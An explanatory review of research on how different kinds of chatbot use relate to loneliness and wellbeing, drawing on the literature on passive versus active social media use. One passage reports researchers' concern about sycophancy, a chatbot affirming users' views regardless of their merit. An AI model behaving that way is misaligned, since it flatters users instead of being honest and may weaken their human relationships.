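# Do Different Ways of Using Chatbots Have Different Effects on Wellbeing?

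## Kinds of chatbot use and measures of wellbeing

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants that can fix a spreadsheet formula, explain a tax rule or discuss a quarrel with a sister. Others exist mainly to provide company, and let the user talk to a character with a name and a personality. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how regular use affects people, particularly whether it makes them more or less lonely. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because people use chatbots in so many different ways.

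Suppose Ruth and Owen each spend thirty minutes a day with ChatGPT. Ruth drafts reports for work, while Owen talks about a breakup. A researcher who records only minutes would count them as the same kind of user, but few people would expect both uses to have the same effect on how lonely they feel or how often they see their friends. To test whether the effects differ, researchers first need to define what counts as a way of using a chatbot and what counts as wellbeing.

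### What "way of using" can mean

The obvious difference between the two is purpose, or what each wants from the conversation. Ruth wants to get something done, which is instrumental use. Owen's use is harder to classify. If he wants to calm down or make sense of what happened, that is emotional use, which means turning to a chatbot to manage feelings or talk through a personal difficulty. If he has come to treat the chatbot as someone to spend the evening with, that is companionship use, and he could do it without mentioning the breakup.

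The topic of a conversation does not determine its purpose. Owen might spend his half hour on a letter to the landlord about the lease he shared with his ex, which is a personal topic with an instrumental purpose. Researchers who sort conversations by topic run into the same difficulty. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and others a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The non-personal list also included whether to confront a neighbour who is loud at night, though that question can be personal.

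Uses also differ in motive, meaning why the person took the matter to a chatbot and not to somebody else. Ruth may do it because it is quick, or because she dreads asking her manager a basic question. Owen may have friends who would gladly listen, but not at two in the morning, or he may have nobody. The transcripts could look identical whatever the reason. Such circumstances do seem to be linked to how people use chatbots. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it.

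Researchers can measure the amount of use in minutes per day, messages, or months since the person opened an account. The choice matters because Owen's half hour may be limited to one bad fortnight, while Ruth's has gone on for two years. Some measures of amount also include other things. The "intensity" scale that Zhang and colleagues used covers daily minutes, but also whether people feel proud to tell others about their chatbot use and whether they would be sorry to lose it. More intense users on that scale reported higher wellbeing. In the same survey, people who used the platform mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than people with other main reasons. Researchers who combined amount and purpose would have missed these opposite associations with wellbeing.

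The last sense is the type of product. Ruth and Owen both use a general assistant, and Owen could have the same conversation with a companion character. The evidence suggests that the type of product is a poor guide to its purpose for the user, though many arguments about "AI companions" treat the two as the same. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots about a year later, 43.8% had at first described them as something like a tool or an assistant, slightly more than the 40.2% who had described a supportive companion.

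The number of people counted as companionship users depends heavily on how researchers identify them. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 11.8% chose companionship when they had to pick one main reason for using the chatbot. When the same people described their relationship with it in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. That last figure surely includes some storytelling and role-play, so it shouldn't be taken as the true share of companionship users, and the gap between it and the 11.8% doesn't necessarily mean that people were denying companionship use.

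The same person can use chatbots for both productivity and social purposes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users. Of these, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use, but only a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes.

### What researchers measure

"Wellbeing" is similarly loose. Most of the research relies on questionnaires, and the same handful of outcomes keeps coming up.

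| Outcome | Sample item | Scale | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | "I feel isolated from others" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Fang and colleagues |
| Social contact | Number of friends seen or heard from in the past week | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | Fang and colleagues |
| Mood | "I feel good most of the time" | 1 to 7 (strongly agree) | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
| Life satisfaction | "I am satisfied with my life" | 1 to 7 (strongly agree) | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
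| Emotional dependence | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1 to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |
| Problematic use | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | 1 to 5 (agree) | Fang and colleagues |

Loneliness is the felt lack of connection, which is not the same as being alone. The loneliness questionnaire that Fang and colleagues used includes the statement "People are around me but not with me". Social contact concerns behaviour and circumstances, and different measures of it do not always agree. Fang and colleagues asked how many relatives and friends people had heard from or could call on for help. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how much time people spent with others in person each day. Texting with an old friend abroad would raise the first measure but not the second.

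Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Problematic use means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Mood and life satisfaction are more familiar measures, though researchers often include them in a broader score for "thriving". The wellbeing score in both surveys of Character.AI users is an average of six items: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. When that score falls, increased loneliness may explain part of the fall, but a reader can't tell how much without seeing the items separately.

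Some questionnaires also partly measure the behaviour whose effects they are meant to detect. One item on the problematic-use scale is turning to the chatbot to relieve feelings of helplessness or anxiety. Owen would probably agree with that on his first evening, since it is close to the definition of emotional use, and Ruth would not. Another item is spending more and more time on the chatbot. These are only two of the scale's eleven items, so the overlap is partial, but a link between emotional or heavy use and "problematic use" comes partly from the questions themselves.

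Scores for dependence and problematic use also cluster near the bottom of their scales. After a week of the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. When most participants score this low, a small rise in the average may come from a few who changed a lot.

### Why one outcome can change without the others

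Mood can shift within an hour. Loneliness depends more on whether a person feels known and cared for, and social contact more on what they do during the week. After a chat, Owen might feel calmer but no less lonely, and still not have rung his brother. He might also grow dependent on the chatbot because it reliably cheers him up, in which case his mood and dependence scores would both rise. Ruth's reports might improve while she stops asking the colleague across the corridor for advice.

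Researchers have found splits of this sort. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* is an account of an experiment with first-year university students: the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood, but texting with another person did more for loneliness. In an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults over four weeks, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported, talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation and yet lonelier. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and saw loneliness fall, with no statistically significant change in mood or general wellbeing. (A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A non-significant result does not show that nothing happened.)

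Two measures of roughly the same thing can give different results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in connection, though feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. They urge caution about both results.

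### Predicting and causing

In this research, "predict" refers to a statistical association, which is a weaker claim than causation. Companionship use predicts loneliness if knowing how much a person uses chatbots for company helps estimate how lonely they are. It causes loneliness only if the person would have been less lonely had they used the chatbot differently, with the rest of their life unchanged.

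Owen's breakup made him lonely and also led him to use the chatbot. A survey of a thousand people like Owen would find a clear link between emotional use and loneliness even if the conversations had no effect. It could find one even if the conversations helped, as long as they helped less than the breakup hurt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 result may have a similar explanation, because people who already have lower wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them more intensely. Statisticians can compare people of similar age or with similar social circles, but they can adjust only for what somebody measured, so self-selection remains a problem for much of the evidence.

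Knowing the order of events helps in working out what causes what. If people who use chatbots more in March are lonelier in September than others who were equally lonely in March, the September loneliness can't have caused the March use. But the chatbot use might not have caused the loneliness either. A failing marriage, for instance, could already have been leading people to use chatbots more in March and have made them lonelier by September.

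### The main study designs

Researchers have four main ways of getting at the question, and they trade realism against control.

Log-based studies measure use from recorded conversations or usage data instead of asking people to remember it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to flag signs such as a user seeking support, without any human reading the text. They could then compare those labels with survey answers from some of the same users. Logs don't record the rest of a person's life, so when a user's emotional conversations became more frequent, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or an outside event was responsible.

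In a panel survey, researchers question the same people two or more times to see how each person changes. Folk and Dunn questioned their participants four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Participants drop out, sometimes in large numbers. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users in the first round of the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, 439 answered the second.

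In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference between them is much easier to attribute to the assignment. Fang and colleagues assigned both the kind of chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the kind of conversation, and 981 people finished the 28-day trial. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show how any kind of use compares with no use.

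A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop using a technology for a set time. Zhao and colleagues asked one group to abstain from AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. They studied existing users because giving a chatbot to newcomers only shows what the first weeks are like, and newcomers are getting scarce. The design is awkward for the question about Ruth and Owen because abstaining removes every kind of use at once. If Ruth feels less lonely after two weeks without ChatGPT, the reason may be that she stopped using it for reports, or that she also gave up the occasional late-night chat.

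### How to read an effect of 0.1 or 0.3

Because the questionnaires use different scales, researchers often report standardised effects, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. At the start of the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness averaged 2.22 on the four-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A standardised effect of 0.1 is therefore about 0.08 of a point, and an effect of 0.3 is about 0.23.

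The questionnaire has eight items. An average change of 0.08 per item would result if about six people in ten moved one answer by one step, say from "sometimes" feeling left out to "rarely", and everyone else answered as before. An effect of 0.3 is closer to everybody moving two answers by one step each. Or suppose someone picks one person at random from each of two groups whose scores follow a bell curve. The person from the better-off group is the less lonely of the pair 50% of the time with no effect, 53% with an effect of 0.1, and 58% with an effect of 0.3.

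An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, and most individuals would not notice it, but it might still matter across a very large number of users. An average effect of this size could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that a tenth of people shifted by a full standard deviation while the rest did not change. Small effects are also hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a drop in loneliness of 0.10, but they had designed their experiment to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

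Standardised effects come in two forms. The 0.10 from the deactivation experiment is a difference between two randomly assigned groups. Surveys more often report a slope, which is how much the outcome differs between people whose use differs by one standard deviation. In the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people one standard deviation higher in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Because the survey compares people who were not randomly assigned, and one standard deviation of use can be a large difference, we can't conclude that its 0.17 is a larger effect than the experiment's 0.10. Some papers also report unstandardised figures. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.48 in wellbeing for people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship. This figure appears to be in points on a seven-point scale, and would be smaller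 in standard deviations.

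## Passive and active social media use from 2010 to 2026

Researchers asked a similar question about social media long before most people had used a chatbot. Many early studies measured only how much time people spent on Facebook and similar sites, and their results conflicted. One possible reason is that these studies counted an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of looking at other people's holiday photos. Psychologists therefore began to separate active use (posting, commenting or messaging) from passive use (reading or viewing what other people post).

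### From four kinds of activity to two

*The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) traces the distinction between active and passive use to a 2010 study of Facebook by Moira Burke and colleagues. That study used four categories, according to *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life* (Cary, Maas and colleagues, 2024): receiving messages, comments and likes; sending them; broadcasting, which covered posts addressed to everybody, such as status updates; and passive consumption, such as viewing other people's profiles. Later researchers merged sending and broadcasting into "active use", kept "passive use", and dropped the category for what people receive.

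If Owen posts about his breakup and thirty friends write back, then posts again a month later and nobody replies, a researcher who counts posts would record the same active use both times.

In 2017, Philippe Verduyn and colleagues reviewed the evidence and proposed a model of why passive and active use should have opposite effects on wellbeing. As Masciantonio, Bourguignon and colleagues (2021) summarise it in *Don't put all social network sites in one basket*, people who scroll without responding see what others chose to publish about their lives. They compare themselves with those who seem to be doing better (upward social comparison), which makes them envious and lowers their wellbeing. According to the model, people who post or write to others get support and friendly attention. They feel more connected and build social capital, meaning the help and information they can get through people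 they know, and their wellbeing rises.

Each causal chain can fail at several steps. Someone who sees a friend's marathon photo may feel inspired to go running, and someone who posts may get no reply or a nasty one. Valkenburg and colleagues also noticed that the account of active use is inconsistent, because the benefit of posting is supposed to come from reading the replies, and reading is passive use.

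### What the surveys found

Early evidence supported the claim about passive use better than the claim about active use. In 2015, Verduyn and colleagues repeatedly questioned Facebook users during their daily lives. Cary and colleagues report that passive use predicted worse mood in that study, while active use made no difference. Other early results fit both claims. In one diary study, adolescents' life satisfaction rose with active Facebook use and fell with passive use.

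Some longer-term studies raised the question of whether social media use affects wellbeing or the reverse. Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, describe a study by Frison and Eggermont in which browsing predicted more depressive symptoms six months later. In the same study, depressive symptoms predicted more posting. If unhappy people post to cope, a one-off survey could make posting look harmful even where it helps.

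By 2021 there were enough studies to count how often the model's predictions held. Valkenburg and colleagues found 172 associations between active or passive use and either wellbeing or "ill-being", such as depressive symptoms, in 40 survey-based studies published since 2017. Most were correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. An association counted as support if it had the predicted sign and a size of at least 0.10, or 0.05 in studies that followed people over time.

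| Prediction | Associations that supported it |
|---|---|
| More active use, more wellbeing | 22 of 56 |
| More active use, less ill-being | 0 of 36 |
| More passive use, less wellbeing | 7 of 46 |
| More passive use, more ill-being | 15 of 34 |

Only about a quarter of the associations supported the model. This count doesn't show the average effect, and several associations often came from the same study, but if the model held for most people on most platforms, a larger share should have supported it.

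Part of the trouble was that active and passive use are hard to measure. Valkenburg and colleagues found 36 different ways of measuring them in the 40 studies. Three studies classed likes and comments as active, while three classed them as passive. In private chats the distinction nearly disappears because people who send many messages also read many, with correlations between sending and reading ranging from 0.75 to 0.99.

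The largest synthesis, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* (Godard and Holtzman, 2023), is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most of the 897 correlations were smaller than 0.10 in either direction, which means that a difference of one standard deviation in use was associated with a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations in the outcome. Passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes on social media in general, but not in social media groups.

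Some reviewers still think passive use is harmful. Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Greenshaw (2025), in *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health*, examined 43 reviews and concluded that problematic use and passive consumption had the strongest links with poor mental health. However, only a few of those reviews dealt with the active-passive distinction. Their definition of passive use also includes using social media at night and activities centred on appearance. Someone who posts selfies at one in the morning would count as a passive user, and might feel worse the next day mainly from lack of sleep.

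### Scrolling, chatting and posting

If "active use" combines dissimilar activities, studying them separately might reveal clearer effects. In *Scrolling, Chatting, and Posting*, Smout, Slade and colleagues (2025) asked 3,205 Australian adolescents how often they messaged or video-called friends, posted content, and viewed other people's content. They surveyed the same students in 2021 and 2022, at average ages of 14.6 and 15.7.

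In the 2022 survey, one active behaviour was associated with distress and the other with wellbeing. Students who posted every weekday had 1.7 times the odds of high psychological distress compared with those who didn't usually post. Students who messaged or called friends every weekday had 1.4 times the odds of high wellbeing compared with those who usually didn't. Viewing, the passive behaviour, had no clear association with either outcome.

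But how often students did any of the three things in 2021 did not predict their distress or wellbeing a year later, after Smout and colleagues adjusted for how the students were doing at the start. Changes in how often students did these things between the surveys also predicted little. Students who greatly increased their posting had higher odds of distress, but the overall test for changes in posting did not meet the study's significance threshold.

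This is fairly strong evidence against a large, lasting effect of any of the three behaviours on the average student, but weaker evidence against small or short-lived effects. Students reported how many days they did each one, so a glance at Instagram and a four-hour scroll both counted as one day. By 2022, 70% viewed other people's content every weekday, which left few light users for comparison. Measurements a year apart could also miss envy that passes within an afternoon.

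### Differences between people

Researchers can detect shorter-term effects by questioning the same people several times a day. In one Dutch project, Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues sent adolescents six prompts a day for three weeks. They estimated a separate effect for each person by comparing how that person felt after using social media more than usual with how they felt after using it less. Passive use predicted lower wellbeing for 20% of the adolescents. Colasante and colleagues report that Beyens and colleagues also searched the same data for people who fitted the whole model, in which passive use lowers wellbeing and active use raises it, and found one adolescent out of 387.

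Other patterns were more common. Both kinds of use were associated with lower wellbeing for 11% of adolescents and with higher wellbeing for 12%. Who is using social media may therefore matter more than whether they are scrolling or posting. The exact percentages are uncertain because each person's estimate comes from at most 126 prompts, so chance will have put some adolescents in the wrong group. But chance is very unlikely to explain why only one person fits the model.

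Colasante and colleagues ran a similar study with 154 younger Canadian adolescents, who answered up to four prompts a day for two weeks. Both browsing and posting were correlated with stronger negative emotions in the same few hours, slightly more so for posting (0.14) than for browsing (0.08). Participants also browsed in 95% of the periods when they posted, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of posting with a survey.

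### Content and the revised model

In *Social Network Sites and Well-Being*, Masciantonio, Résibois and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to use Facebook, Instagram or Twitter either actively or passively. One experiment had 244 participants and lasted ten minutes, and another had 164 and lasted twenty. Neither the platform nor the type of use had a significant effect on life satisfaction or mood. In the longer experiment, people who saw more positive content ended up with higher life satisfaction and fewer bad feelings. The researchers did not assign the content at random, though, so cheerful people may have had more cheerful feeds or judged them more favourably. Twenty minutes is also too short to test whether months of scrolling harm people's wellbeing.

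The platform seemed to matter more in a survey that Masciantonio and colleagues ran in April 2020 with 793 French-speaking adults under quarantine. Passive Facebook use was associated with more upward comparison, as the model predicts, but passive Twitter use was associated with less. One explanation is that people complain a lot on Twitter, so readers find little to envy there.

Verduyn and colleagues have since revised the model in a way that answers much of this criticism. In the revised model, active use should help mainly when it is warm and other people respond. Passive use should hurt mainly when the content shows other people's achievements in areas that matter to the viewer. For example, a photograph of a friend's new house might upset someone who has just failed to get a mortgage, but not someone who is happy renting. The revised model also allows for differences between users,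 which the original mostly left out.

The revision could explain why passive use looks less harmful in groups, where people often exchange advice, and why messaging a friend and posting to everybody have different associations with wellbeing. But whether use is active or passive no longer explains much. The revision also includes so many conditions that researchers can account for almost any result afterwards unless they write down their predictions first. Godard notes in a dissertation that few researchers have tested whether context changes the effects in the way recent theory predicts.

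### What people report and what devices record

Most of this research relies on people's own estimates of their use, which are often inaccurate. *The Association Between Frequency of Social Media Use, Wellbeing, and Depressive Symptoms* cites a study by Orben and Przybylski in which the correlation between screen use and wellbeing was −0.08 when people estimated their use from memory and −0.02 when they logged it in a diary. Both correlations are tiny, but most of the larger one is due to how use was measured.

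Smout and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between reported and actual use may depend on a person's wellbeing. That would be worse than random error, because if unhappy people overestimate their scrolling, a survey will show a link between scrolling and unhappiness even if everyone scrolls the same amount.

More accurate records of the amount of use have not strengthened the evidence for the model. Two of the studies in the review by Valkenburg and colleagues used logged data, and the links between active use and wellbeing were about as weak as in the other studies. Logs of time or posts also do not record what people saw or who replied.

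To record more of what users do, Cary and colleagues had 70 American students post a selfie and then filmed their phone screens during ten minutes on Instagram. Students who had reported higher life satisfaction beforehand received more likes and comments, a category that researchers had dropped from Burke's scheme. They also viewed more of other people's content, the opposite of what the original model would suggest. Sending likes and comments was not associated with satisfaction. The sample is small, and life satisfaction could easily lead to likes rather than result from them, since happy people with many friends will collect likes quickly.

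### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments avoid much of the uncertainty about cause. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019) before the 2018 American midterm elections. They randomly chose some of the 61% who would give up Facebook for four weeks for less than $102 to be paid to do so. Over 90% of those chosen complied, and fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish the study.

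Deactivating Facebook raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, with small improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Allcott and colleagues calculated that the link between Facebook use and lower wellbeing in their opening survey would have implied an effect of 0.23, about two and a half times the experimental result. The survey estimate may have been larger because people who were already unhappy used Facebook more.

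They also compared people who mostly scrolled with people who interacted more. If passive use does the damage, those who mostly scrolled should have gained more from stopping, but they did not. This is one of the few experimental tests of the distinction that lasted weeks. But because the average effect was only 0.09, they could have missed a moderate difference between the two halves, even with a sample this large.

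Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same researchers, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, joined a much larger team that ran a trial with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team paid some to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one week. Staying off for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes in the project. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement is about what would result if 4% of people said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

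The effects may be larger for some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, giving up Instagram improved the index by 0.111, while the Facebook effect was larger in people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trials, and the results may not apply to the rest. Both trials also took place just before elections, when a break from political news might help more than usual, although politically engaged users did not benefit significantly more in 2020.

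The results of smaller trials had varied much more. Among the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared with theirs, one with 151 people had found an improvement of 0.02 and another with 140 people had found one of 0.47. The average, weighted towards the more precise trials, was 0.11. The two big experiments make it unlikely that a break of a few weeks typically has a much larger effect than that. They can't show what would happen if a whole school or country stopped at the same time, because each participant's friends were still online.

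### Does social media replace contact or encourage it?

A popular explanation for any harm from social media is displacement, in which a technology takes away the time or the occasion for contact with other people. Someone who spends an evening on Facebook might otherwise have spent it with friends. The rival claim, stimulation, is that social media makes contact easier, so people keep up with friends they would have lost and arrange dinners that would never have happened. People who quit should see more of others if displacement is correct, and less if stimulation is.

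Participants in the 2018 experiment freed about an hour a day by leaving Facebook. They reported spending more time with friends and family, an increase of 0.16 standard deviations, which is consistent with Facebook displacing time with other people. But they also reported similar increases in watching television alone and somewhat larger ones in other solitary activities. The number of friends they met in a week did not change significantly.

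In the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues checked this against app-tracking data from over a quarter of the participants. Leaving Facebook cut time on its app by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only 9. People who left Instagram saved 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. Earlier self-reports had suggested a bigger shift to life offline. Phone data leave out computers and television, so they don't show how people spent the whole day, but they make a large increase in socializing unlikely. People who left Instagram also seem to have felt slightly better without spending more time offline. If that improvement is real, this suggests it came from what they were no longer seeing.

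Some evidence supports stimulation too. *Support from Social Media during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an experiment in which people who used social media actively for ten minutes felt more connected and less isolated than people who stayed off it. No group was told to scroll, so the result can't show that the difference came from using social media actively. Cary and colleagues mention another trial in which people who gave up all social media for a week became lonelier than those who kept using it.

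Both accounts can be right, depending on what the person would otherwise have done. Social media could displace few dinners with friends during a quarantine, but it might displace one on an ordinary Friday if the person has friends nearby and would have called them. The 2020 experiment also let participants keep using WhatsApp and Messenger, so it did not test what happens when people lose their easiest way of reaching one another.

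### Sorting uses into good and bad

Researchers used active and passive use as stand-ins for things they thought would affect people more directly, chiefly support and envy. Measuring those things themselves would be better. *Does imitating the "hand-gesture dance" on social media reduce anxiety?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies in which communication and positive online experiences were associated with higher wellbeing, and social comparison with lower wellbeing. Active use was also associated with higher wellbeing, so the distinction between active and passive use still has some value.

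But a researcher who uses categories close to the outcome, such as how an experience feels, has partly assumed the answer, because people who report pleasant experiences online can be expected to report feeling good. A useful category has to describe what someone does, or what they get back, in terms that a researcher can record without asking whether it made them happy. For example, a researcher could use whether a friend replied within a day, but probably not whether the conversation was "meaningful".

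A good test would also change one type of use and keep the others the same. The deactivation trials removed every use of an app at once, and the experiments that separated scrolling from posting lasted twenty minutes at most. Researchers could ask some people to stop scrolling for a month but keep messaging friends, and ask others to do the reverse. The same design could work for chatbots, though with categories that suit a conversation better than a feed.

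## Applying the social media distinctions to chatbots

Burke and colleagues distinguished four kinds of Facebook activity in 2010, but only two of them, sending and receiving messages, have a counterpart in chatbot use. Because a chatbot answers every message, the number sent and the number received are almost identical. Users can't broadcast, because there is no audience, and they can't browse other people's profiles. Nearly all chatbot use is therefore active by the social media definition, since users have to ask for even the long answers they read.

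### Envy, support and displacement

Passive use of social media was thought to lower wellbeing mainly by making people envy others' lives, such as their holidays or new houses. That reason doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but users can still compare their abilities with it. *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, a study of language students who revised their writing with AI, includes the comment "It always writes better than I do". This comparison might discourage a student, though perhaps less than doing worse than a classmate would.

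The explanation for the benefits of active use can't account for why some chatbot users do worse than others. In the revised model, active use helps mainly when it is warm and the other side responds. A chatbot is nearly always warm and always responds, so almost everyone who talks to one should benefit. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *AI Technology panic* that older technologies carry messages between people, whereas people communicate with AI directly, and its feedback is usually positive and undemanding. They therefore predicted that dependence on AI would not lead to later anxiety or depression.

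They tested this with 3,843 Chinese adolescents, who filled in questionnaires in the spring and autumn of 2022. Dependence in spring did not predict depression in autumn (a standardised slope of 0.018, not statistically significant), while depression in spring did predict dependence in autumn (0.104). But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so most of these adolescents were probably thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, which were poor at conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a warm and fluent chatbot protects anyone.

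Other researchers see the constant warmth as a risk. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, point to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views regardless of their merit. They suggest that a partner who rarely disagrees could make human relationships, with their demands, less appealing. A chatbot also can't provide much of what psychologists call social capital, such as the spare room a friend might offer Owen if he needs somewhere to stay after the breakup.

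Displacement applies to chatbots more readily than envy or support does, because any use takes time. The competing hypothesis, stimulation, is harder to apply. Facebook can lead to dinner with a friend because the friend is also on Facebook, but a chatbot doesn't put its user in touch with anyone. It could still help indirectly, for instance if Owen used it to work out what to say to his brother and then rang him. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which people who used more AI had more social capital than non-users, but this may be because well-connected people hear about new technology sooner.

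### Possible successors to passive use

Passive chatbot use could mean taking answers without effort. In the study of language students, "passive AI reliance" meant accepting the AI's revisions without judging them. Other students compared the suggestions with what they had meant to say, changed their instructions and rejected some of the results. This difference plausibly matters for learning. In a review of 37 studies, Dagnino and colleagues found converging evidence that heavy reliance on AI for thinking is associated with weaker skills and with worse performance when the AI is unavailable. Whether such reliance also makes people sadder or lonelier is a separate question.

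*Beyond Frequency* (Cao, Zhai and Zheng, 2026), a survey of 3,283 Chinese university students, comes closest to testing whether these distinctions apply to chatbots. Depressive symptoms were associated with what students used AI for, but not clearly with how often they used it. Students who used it to look things up or to translate had slightly fewer symptoms (standardised slopes of −0.089 and −0.058). Those who used it for help with writing (0.060), help with programming (0.057), or chat or emotional companionship (0.039) had slightly more.

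This only partly fits the idea that handing over one's work is bad for wellbeing. Students can delegate essays and code, but translation is at least as easy to delegate, and its association was in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues also recorded only which purposes students ticked, so a student who argues with the chatbot over every paragraph and one who submits an essay it wrote would both have ticked "writing assistance". Depression also makes writing harder, so it could lead students to seek help. Adding all eight purposes to the statistical model increased the share of variation in symptoms it explained only from 3.8% to 5.9%.

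Aimless chatting is closer to what people dislike about scrolling. Someone opens the app out of boredom, types whatever comes to mind and loses track of time for forty minutes. *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)* reports that large reviews have found robust links between boredom and problematic use of smartphones and the internet, which gives some reason for concern about chatbots. However, no study appears to have directly compared how aimless and goal-directed chatbot use relate to wellbeing.

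Aimless use is also hard to define. Someone who starts with no plan and spends an hour asking a chatbot about Byzantine emperors may enjoy it more than someone who uses one to do a tax return. Researchers would have to ask people what they intend to do before they start, because people will tend to see an enjoyable hour as purposeful afterwards. Researchers could also assign purposeful use by asking some participants to use a chatbot only for tasks they had written down in advance.

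Some AI products do more than respond to users. Scrolling through a feed of AI-generated videos is passive use in the original sense, and it could cause envy if the people in the videos look real. Some companion apps message the user first, which is more like a notification than a feed. Researchers can see from logs who began each conversation, so they could measure the effect of unprompted messages more easily than the effect of aimless chatting.

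### Four motives for using AI

Several researchers have sorted chatbot use by motive instead of adapting the distinction between passive and active use. The most common classification comes from Huang and colleagues, who revised a questionnaire about smart speakers. Their version covers four motives with three statements each, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| Motive | Sample statement | Theory behind it |
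|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | "I use AI to search for and obtain the information I need" | People choose media that meet practical needs |
| Entertainment | "I use AI to entertain myself and relax" | People choose media that give pleasure |
| Social | "I use AI as a way to avoid being alone" | People need to belong, and seek attachment when distressed |
| Escape | "I use AI as a way to escape from family, friends, or other problems" | People flee unpleasant thoughts about themselves |

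One person can score high on all four motives, so they don't describe separate types of user. In *AI赋能还是隐忧?*, a study of Chinese university students, the group with high scores on every motive had the worst mental health, and the group with strong instrumental and entertainment motives had the best. Social and escape motives tend to go together. In *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, Chen, Miao and Yang (2026) surveyed 1,258 students and found that the link between these two motives was among the strongest in their data. These motives and social anxiety were the main predictors of dependence on AI.

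Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern over time, with adolescents who had stronger social or escape motives in spring reporting more dependence in autumn (slopes of about 0.11). Entertainment and instrumental motives did not predict dependence. Depression and anxiety in spring also predicted stronger social and escape motives in autumn. Self-selection is therefore a serious problem for any comparison of motives, because wanting to escape into a chatbot may partly be a symptom of already feeling bad.

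Classifying use by motive leaves out one common kind of emotional use. Suppose Owen wants to understand why the relationship ended. He is facing the problem rather than escaping it, and he isn't looking up information in the ordinary sense or avoiding being alone.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) address this by measuring motives and actual uses separately. The two can differ. Ruth may ask for help with an email to her manager and end up discussing why the manager frightens her. Owen may use ChatGPT to write a dating profile because he is lonely. In the paper's one-year follow-up, people with stronger instrumental motives also tended to report more emotional use later.

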